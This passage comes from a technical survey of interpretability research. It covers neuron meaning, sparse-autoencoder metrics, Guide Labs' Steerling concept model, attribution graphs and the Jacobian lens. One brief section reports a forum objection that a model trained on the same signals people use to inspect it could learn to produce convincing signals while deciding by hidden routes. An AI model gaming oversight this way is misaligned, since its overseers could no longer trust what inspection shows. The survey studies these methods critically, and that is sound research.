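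Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones as training continues. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, he describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. Cammarata says he helped propose both explanations and now believes recursive generalization was basically right.

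The inputs that activate a feature sometimes seem unrelated but have a hidden connection. Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to URLs written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the URLs, he found words with "pr" in them.

A determined person can find some connection between almost any two things, so a proposed meaning is more convincing if it predicts responses to new inputs, which is also how researchers score SAE labels. The V-shape explanation does fairly well by this standard. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The explanation of the "iy" neuron is harder to defend, because someone who knew only its original meaning would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself".

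#### The numbers

Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. How strictly he defined "one main meaning" probably affects the figure much more.

For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counted neuron *poles*, meaning the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These audits are preliminary, and the technical companion paper is still to come, according to IBTimes UK.

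Many readers compared the 90% with the 2023 project, which managed to interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. As Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, this is not a like-for-like comparison:

- The 90% comes from a different and much larger model. For GPT-2 XL itself, the new figure is 70%.
- The 90% counts poles. A neuron with an unrelated meaning at each end has two meanings, but each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles have a single job and the two ends of a neuron are independent, both ends have a single job in only 81% of neurons.
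- The 1.7% measures whether the automated tools of 2023 could describe a neuron well, so a neuron with one clear meaning that the tools missed would count as a failure. The new figures measure whether a neuron appears to have one main meaning, and they allow for offshoots that a short description might not predict.

The last difference can change the result for the same neuron. Someone who studied only the strongest examples of the "God" feature from earlier would think its label was accurate, but the label is wrong for 70% of the texts that activate the feature. A valid comparison would require scoring new labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons with the 2023 method.

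Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with only 1,600 entries. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the concepts they write to the stream must overlap. SAEs trained on the residual stream would then still have overlapping concepts to separate, though SAEs trained on MLP neurons would be harder to justify.

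#### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

His more basic objection is that we may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. In the Hindustan Times account, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labelling each neuron separately wouldn't reveal this, and checking every combination is impractical because GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

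I think this objection is right for safety work, where the rare exception may be what matters. Other researchers are also sceptical. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a part responds to is very different from knowing how the parts produce an answer.

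Cammarata replies, in effect, that understanding accumulates. Each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword, so the work should get easier as more of the network becomes clear. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels the suggestion highly speculative.

Some independent evidence suggests that neurons work together in understandable groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* identifies thousands of neuron communities without specifying their behaviours in advance. These behaviours include completing fixed phrases and doing arithmetic. But the communities cover only a small share of prompts, far short of the complete account Nanda is asking for.

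## How much of the activations and outputs is accounted for

A dictionary could miss much of what the model computes even if every feature in it had an accurate label. Researchers therefore measure how much of an activation the features reconstruct, and how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

The *fraction of variance explained* compares the reconstruction error with the natural variation in the activations:

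variance explained = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and Var sums the variances of all entries. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always outputs the average activation scores 0. Suppose an activation has three entries with variances of 90, 6 and 4. A dictionary that reconstructs the first entry exactly and replaces the other two with their averages explains 90% of the variance, even if the model relies mainly on those two.

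*Loss recovered* measures the damage to the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers measure the loss of the normal model, the loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, and the loss when they delete the activation by setting it to zero. Then

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_model) / (L_deleted − L_model)

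Suppose the loss is 2.5 with the original activations, 2.7 with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, and 12.5 with the activations deleted. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 and deletion raises it by 10, so the dictionary recovers 1 − 0.2/10 = 98% of the loss.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because deletion is a very weak baseline. A model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5, so a model with a loss of 12.5 does worse than random guessing. Measured against this baseline, a fairly crude reconstruction can score above 90%.

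A more informative measure is how much less computing power it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss. In the scaling experiments in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, found that the loss of ordinary language models fell in proportion to C^−0.06, where C is the computing power used in training. At that rate, a rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.7 is equivalent to training with only 28% of the computing power, since (2.5/2.7)^(1/0.06) ≈ 0.28. A dictionary that recovers 98% of the loss can therefore lose the benefit of most of the computing power used in training.

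OpenAI researchers made this comparison for GPT-4 in 2024. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that when they inserted their dictionary of 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Both the model and the dictionary are now old, so this result is weak evidence of what current dictionaries achieve. The comparison also covers only average loss, and a model with a damaged activation may fail at different tasks than a model with less training.

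### Why scores from different layers and models don't compare

Loss recovered depends heavily on where in the network the activation comes from. Deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far. Deleting the output of one MLP removes a single contribution to the stream, and the loss might rise only from 2.5 to 2.8. If a dictionary for that MLP gives a loss of 2.56, it recovers 1 − 0.06/0.3 = 80%. This is a much lower score than the residual-stream dictionary's 98%, even though the MLP dictionary increases the loss by less than a third as much.

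Variance explained has a similar problem. If massive activations put most of a layer's variance in a single direction, a dictionary could score well just by reconstructing that direction. In a layer without such a direction, a dictionary would have to learn many features to reach the same score.

Scores should therefore be reported with the settings used to measure them. For example, Korznikov and colleagues measured a score of 85% for a fully trained dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, which can't be compared directly with a score for another layer, model or L0.

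Even within one model, results vary considerably by layer. He and colleagues tested dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B, at L0 values of 80 and 160. In the first two layers, the dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance. They preserved markedly less in the next few layers, then gradually more towards the end of the network. Dictionaries for attention outputs generally preserved less. The wider attention dictionary was also less stable than the narrower one at the same L0, which He and colleagues tentatively attribute to feature splitting and absorption.

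Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The extra features evidently captured small parts of the activation that mattered to later layers, so variance explained alone would have greatly understated their usefulness.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error could consist of features that the dictionary hasn't learned, or of something that no list of directions would capture. Engels and colleagues proposed a way to separate these in 2024, which O'Neill and colleagues also use:

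1. Subtract the rebuilt activation from the original to get the error.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation.
3. Add the predicted error to the rebuilt activation. The variance that is still missing is the nonlinear part.

A linear map can predict the error caused by a missing feature. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for one London borough, whose direction v has length 1 and is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. The error then contains (v · x)v, which is a linear function of the activation x. But a linear map can't predict all the errors of the earlier dictionary of three directions in a plane. That dictionary rebuilds d₁ and d₂ perfectly when each occurs alone, but only half of d₁ + d₂. A linear map that predicts no error for d₁ and none for d₂ must also predict none for their sum.

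Engels and colleagues found that much of the error was linearly predictable, which suggests that many features were missing. Consistent with this, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. If missing features explain the linearly predictable error, a wider dictionary should shrink it by learning more of them. A wider dictionary won't necessarily shrink the nonlinear error, which may come from the limits of the encoder or from concepts that don't have a single direction.

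A dictionary's error can be linearly predictable even when no features are missing. If a dictionary rebuilt every activation at 90% of its true length, the error would be 10% of the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly. O'Neill and colleagues checked for this kind of shrinkage and found almost none in their own dictionaries or in Gemma Scope's.

#### Dictionaries for one subject

O'Neill and colleagues argue that general dictionaries waste their capacity on common patterns. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The dictionaries had between 16,000 and 1 million features, with target L0 values from 20 to about 650. On medical text, these dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries and recovered more of the loss.

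Their features were also more specific, with examples including taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear. Some of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text instead responded to the word "often", forms of "get", or the articles "a" and "an". However, the automated comparison of labels used a medical dictionary with about twice as many features as the Gemma Scope one.

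Unsurprisingly, a dictionary trained on medical text does better on medical text. Some of the advantage may also come from testing on text the dictionaries had already seen, since training used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens. The results still give a practical reason to choose a dictionary's training text to suit its purpose. O'Neill and colleagues cite a related case in which dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chat conversations did.

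The medical dictionaries left an error that was harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if they had learned more of the relevant features. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining nonlinear part as smaller, but they report a higher value for it than for Gemma Scope. They define that value as a share of the activation's total variance, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose a general dictionary misses 35% of the variance, of which 20 points are linear and 15 nonlinear, while a medical one misses 20%, of which 2 are linear and 18 nonlinear. The medical dictionary's total error is smaller, but its nonlinear error is larger. If the real results look like this, narrowing the subject helps with missing features but doesn't reduce the nonlinear error.

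### A model trained to use concepts

Another approach is to build the concepts into the model from the beginning. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters released in February 2026. Steerling is a diffusion model, so it learned to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several positions in a block at once.

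Just before the output, a *concept module* splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of directions for about 33,000 *known* concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum for about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. The score for a token y is still the dot product h · W_y, where W_y is the token's stored vector, so it splits in the same way:

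score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two terms split further into contributions from individual concepts. After the last stage of training, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position. When a version of the model answered a question about putting all one's savings into one stock, the top known concepts for one passage included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". They also included "Small Number Representations", which is less obviously helpful as an explanation.

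Guide Labs generated the labels automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags, and the company grouped these into concepts. A smaller model then marked the concepts in all of the training text. The company tested 100 concepts by showing people their characteristic words. People recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. On a smaller set, people rated the automatic labels slightly above labels written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). The test suggests that most of the library is meaningful, but it covered words in the training text, not what the model later learned to do with each concept.

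#### What the 88% measures

In its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company says that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. The longer paper gives 85.1% before the last stage of training and 87.6% after it. The calculation is

share = (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

averaged over predictions on text held out from training.

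This counts known and discovered concepts together, so it isn't the share that passes through named concepts alone. The discovered concepts need interpretation, just as SAE features do. They also overlap heavily, because Guide Labs restricted all 100,000 discovered directions to a 256-dimensional subspace to save memory.

The concepts' share of a token's score can also differ greatly from their share of the model's choice between tokens, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Suppose the concepts add 6 to the scores of both "yes" and "no", and the remainder adds 1 to "yes" and nothing to "no". The formula gives the concepts 6/7, or 86%, of the score for "yes", but only the remainder makes "yes" more likely than "no".

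A better test is to delete the remainder and measure the change in performance. Guide Labs reports only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is fairly good evidence that the known and discovered concepts together carry most of what the model needs for those tasks. It doesn't show that the known concepts alone would be enough. Testing that would require deleting the discovered concepts as well.

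#### The cost in capability

Guide Labs reports that Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The models it is compared with, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, average about 58%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling's average is higher than LLaMA2's only because of a school mathematics benchmark, where Steerling scored 44.4% and LLaMA2 scored 13.1%. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling averages about one point less than LLaMA2. All of the comparison models are well behind the best current models.

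These models differ in training data and design, so comparing them can't isolate how much the concept module reduces performance. Guide Labs made a cleaner comparison by training much smaller models with and without the module. It concludes that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at any scale. Part of the reduction should shrink in larger models, since a library of fixed size takes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling.

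But the fitted curves also imply that, with unlimited training, ordinary next-token models would reach a lower loss with the module (1.19) than without it (1.86). Guide Labs says the smallest models make the improvement look artificially steep because the library is too large for them. That explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the curves a weak guide to the module's effect on loss in very large models.

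#### Steering through the concept module

A model with a built-in direction for each concept ought to be easy to steer, since nobody has to estimate the direction afterwards. Guide Labs tested this by adding concept directions to the activations in several layers before the concept module. A language model gave the output two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

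| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before the last stage, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before the last stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the last stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but damaged the text so much that prompting did better overall. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any strength Guide Labs tried. The company attributes this to the model having been trained without added directions.

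In the last stage, the company therefore trained the model to respond to the concepts' directions. It added a concept's direction at positions where the concept belonged, then rewarded the model for activating the concept and for predicting words associated with it. This improved steering to about the level that prompting had reached on the earlier version. The paper doesn't give a prompting score for the final version in the same comparison, so it is unclear whether steering works as well as prompting on that version.

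*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a separate company test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The test compares steered text only with unsteered text, so it doesn't show whether prompting would have worked better than steering.

The linear path to the output helps explain why removing a concept can make unrelated tokens more likely. Subtracting the concept's direction lowers the scores of tokens that point along it and raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept, words like "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now subtracts only the positive contributions.

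Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concepts in its Steerling model reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% on prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. Part of the method copies the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response to a harmful prompt. Guide Labs gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts, although someone could apply the same pattern to those too. It says the method beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model, not Steerling, so the difference may have nothing to do with the methods.

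All of these figures come from the company that makes the model. The base model's weights are public, so other researchers can check many of these figures.

#### Does training towards labels make the concepts real?

A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that a model trained to match labelled concepts could look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to check it. The model could learn to produce the right signals while reaching its answers in some other way.

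The linear path partly answers this objection, because the effect of changing a known concept's activation can be calculated in advance if everything else in the module is held fixed. Raising the activation by 0.1, for example, changes each token's score by exactly 0.1 times the dot product of the concept's direction and that token's vector.

But the same would be true of adding any direction to the final activation of any language model, leaving aside a rescaling step. The three parts add up exactly to h only because Guide Labs defines the remainder as ε = h − k − u. If the module gave every concept a meaningless activation, the remainder would make up the difference, and the unedited model would produce the same output. An ordinary SAE on the last layer gives an equally exact split if its reconstruction error counts as one of the parts.

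Steerling differs mainly in its training, which discourages it from relying on the remainder. Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of ε during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% in the last stage. It also considered leaving out the remainder entirely, which would raise the concept share to 100% by definition, but kept it because removing it from a smaller trial model reduced capability too much.

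*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into an image classifier and passes only the rebuilt activation to the later layers, leaving out whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. The rest of the network uses a special kind of layer that allows each class score to be written as an exact sum of concept contributions. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The score depends only on the concepts, though people still have to work out what each one means. The weights in the sum change with the image, so a contribution of 4.3% doesn't imply that removing yellow would lower the score by 4.3%. In Steerling, the weights in the last step are fixed, so its contributions do predict the effect of an edit at that step.

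Neither design guarantees that a concept represents only what its label describes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, a problem called *concept leakage*. Suppose the concept has an activation of 0.9 for men's sport and 0.7 for women's sport. Both values correctly indicate sport, but the difference could help the model choose between "he" and "she". The label would then be incomplete, even though the concept's contributions would still be exact.

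To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept activations with the labelled ones during training. It phased this out in the last stage because there are no labels when people use the model. By the end, the model relied entirely on its own activations, which leaves more room for hidden information to leak through, although most of that stage still included a penalty for failing to match the labels. Guide Labs also had a language model rate how well each concept's label matches the tokens it most promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This check could expose a plainly wrong label, but a "sports" concept that promotes sports words would pass even if it also carried information about gender.

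## Tracing a model's computation through features

A dictionary that reconstructed every activation perfectly would still not explain how one activation leads to the next. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One dictionary shows a Texas feature active in an early layer, and another shows an Austin feature active in a later one. The dictionaries would give the same reconstructions whether the model first identified the state and then used it to find the capital, or linked Dallas directly to Austin and activated the Texas feature only as a by-product.

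### Transcoders

The MLPs make it hard to tell these possibilities apart. Each one passes its input through thousands of neurons, and a feature's effect depends on what else is in the input. A *transcoder* is a more readable substitute for an MLP. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where ŷ is the decoder's output.

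A transcoder feature i with strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ adds fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) directly to the reading of a transcoder feature j in a later layer, where eⱼ is j's encoder row. This leaves aside the rescaling step. For example, if the strength is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, i adds 1.5. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so only the strength has to be measured.

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which Anthropic published in March 2025, extended the idea with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often build up a concept over several layers. Separate transcoders for each layer would represent this as a chain of nearly identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder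 can use a single feature. One step in the transcoder may then correspond to several steps in the model.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP in a model with transcoder features, while keeping the original attention, gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model, using 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. Each layer may be fairly accurate, since small errors add up over 18 layers, but the replacement model is still far from a full account of the original.

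To study a single prompt, they correct these errors by adding an *error node* at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each earlier one). The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. As with the remainder in Guide Labs' concept module, the match is exact by definition, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

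Once attention and rescaling are frozen, the contributions between features are linear and can be drawn as an *attribution graph*. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. No arrows lead into an error node, so influence that starts there is unexplained. Larger dictionaries reduced the influence of error nodes, but it remained substantial. The full graphs are also too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them to about a tenth of their nodes, which loses roughly another 20% of the explanation.

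### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the Dallas question in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows these steps:

1. Features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" contribute to features that promote the names of capitals in general.
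3. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features both contribute to features that promote "Austin".
4. Those features raise the score of "Austin".

The diagram also has an arrow directly from Dallas to the Austin features, so the model seems to use the direct association alongside the two-step route. The researchers grouped related features by hand and named the groups, which makes the diagram look tidier than the underlying graph.

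They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Texas features weakened the Austin features but had little effect on features that promote capitals in general, as the graph predicts. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". Some replacements needed stronger activations than others. These results are good evidence that the model looks up a capital using its representation of the state, at least some of the time.

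Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They add that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". For some tasks, why the model attends where it does is the main thing to explain. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the last position may copy the letter of the option it attends to most. The graph would then show the letter B moving to the output, but not how the model chose B.

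Later work from Anthropic in 2025 partly fills this gap. Before normalisation, the attention score between two positions is a dot product of two vectors, each computed linearly from the activation at one of the positions. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For instance, the position where a model answers a multiple-choice question might attend to option B because a feature there marks that option as correct.

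A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. If two concepts always occur together in the training text, the transcoder could compute the output from one while the model uses the other. The error in the graph would become apparent only when someone changed one concept without the other, so graphs need to be tested by intervention.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids transcoders and their errors by tracing contributions between the model's own MLP neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. On questions like the Dallas one, small groups of neurons performed steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

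*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights instead of the activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, trained so that, for any one input, removing all but a few of them barely changes the output. The method can in principle treat attention and MLPs alike. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version in early 2025 and tested it on small models where they knew the correct decomposition.

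### The Jacobian lens

A less ambitious approach looks for the intermediate concepts without tracing every step between them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) does this by identifying which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method improves on the *logit lens*, which compares an activation from the middle of the network with the stored vector for every token, as though the activation came from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers represent concepts differently, so the logit lens often gives fragments of unrelated words there.

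The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the form used at the last layer. It uses the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry of the first vector on each entry of the second. E stands for an average over positions and 1,000 ordinary text passages. The lens then scores every token:

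lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U contains the stored token vectors, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. W_U J_ℓ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction labelled with its token.

Averaging over contexts is meant to separate a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose a push along a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in the 2% of contexts that ask for a capital, and that of "France" by 1 in the 40% of contexts where the country could come up. The average effects are 0.06 and 0.4, so the lens associates the direction with "France".

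*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept in layers 22–24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws".

The *tuned lens* also uses a linear map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. This makes it better at predicting the next token but worse at finding intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found the concepts most reliably on all six, though its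 advantage over the logit lens was small on two. The J-lens needed only 10 passages to beat both other lenses.

The J-lens also picks up concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the readings included "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, they included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings in Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49, matching the order of the calculation.

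### The J-space

There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so the token directions can usually add up to any activation if there is no limit on how many are used. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

where each v is the J-lens direction for some token, each c is zero or positive, and k is usually at most 25. This is much like the decoder of an SAE, except that every direction comes with a word attached. To find the J-space part of an activation, they search for the sparse sum closest to it.

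They chose 25 by adding directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. This typically happened at around 25 directions in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. With 25 directions, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Variance is a poor measure of how much later layers use a direction, so this doesn't mean that the J-space contains 10% of the information.

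Twenty-five directions also don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readings at any one time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, the readings soon included nearly all 80 words on the list, even those the model hadn't reached. The directions seem to represent animals as a category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the readings within a few words.

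The J-space resembles what neuroscientists call a *global workspace*, a small shared store that many specialised processes in the brain can access. To test this comparison, the researchers measured how strongly later parts of the network respond to J-lens directions. The next MLP amplified these directions up to about 10 times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads passed them on to other positions. Some of this is expected, since the method picks directions by their effect on the model's output.

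### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap the strengths of two concepts. For directions v_s and v_t, they form a matrix V with those two columns and compute the strengths c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which accounts for any overlap between the directions. The new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. If the spider direction has a strength of 3 and the ant direction 0.2, the swap gives spider 0.2 and ant 3. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

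This swap changed the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the plan was affecting the model's choice of words before it reached the rhyme. Across 50 two-step factual questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

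Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. It is also evidence against the alternative explanation that the spider direction already contains some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

A model can also use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was weak in the lens, as one would expect, because exchanging strengths of, say, 0.3 and 0.2 changes almost nothing.

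Activations contain other information about the same concepts, so the researchers also tested whether the J-space part matters more than the rest. They computed directions for intermediate concepts from averages, without using the J-lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they prevented it from altering the J-space in later layers. In a similar test, they asked the model to name an item it had chosen from a category. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size. This result is less surprising than the one for intermediate concepts, because it follows partly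 from how J-lens directions are defined, which is by their effect on what the model says.

#### The same fact, used in two ways

The most informative swap replaced "Spanish" with "French" when Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

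"Spanish" was readable in the J-lens in all of these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. In this single model and passage, being able to read a concept did not show that the model used it to answer.

Similarly, when the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right place even though no character counts appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, counts did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space to report information or use it flexibly, but can do well-practised tasks without it. They have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

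### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the contents of the J-space more generally. At each position, over a range of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the 10 most active J-lens directions. They kept any directions for the model's 10 most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. A stronger version covered more layers.

Even the heavy version had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, spotted the odd one out, classified sentiment, judged grammar or found an answer in a passage. But accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and the model became worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because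 the text then held the intermediate results.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes the lost abilities as higher-order thinking and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. But the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, also fell below Haiku's level. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing between options or copying from a text, while most of those it failed require it to produce its own words. The suppression may therefore impair the model's ability to produce specific words as well as its reasoning. The swap experiments are better evidence about reasoning because they test a prediction that the model will give a particular new answer.

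Suppression also made the model's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical. It did the same to descriptions of imagined people, so the effect isn't specific to what the model says about itself.

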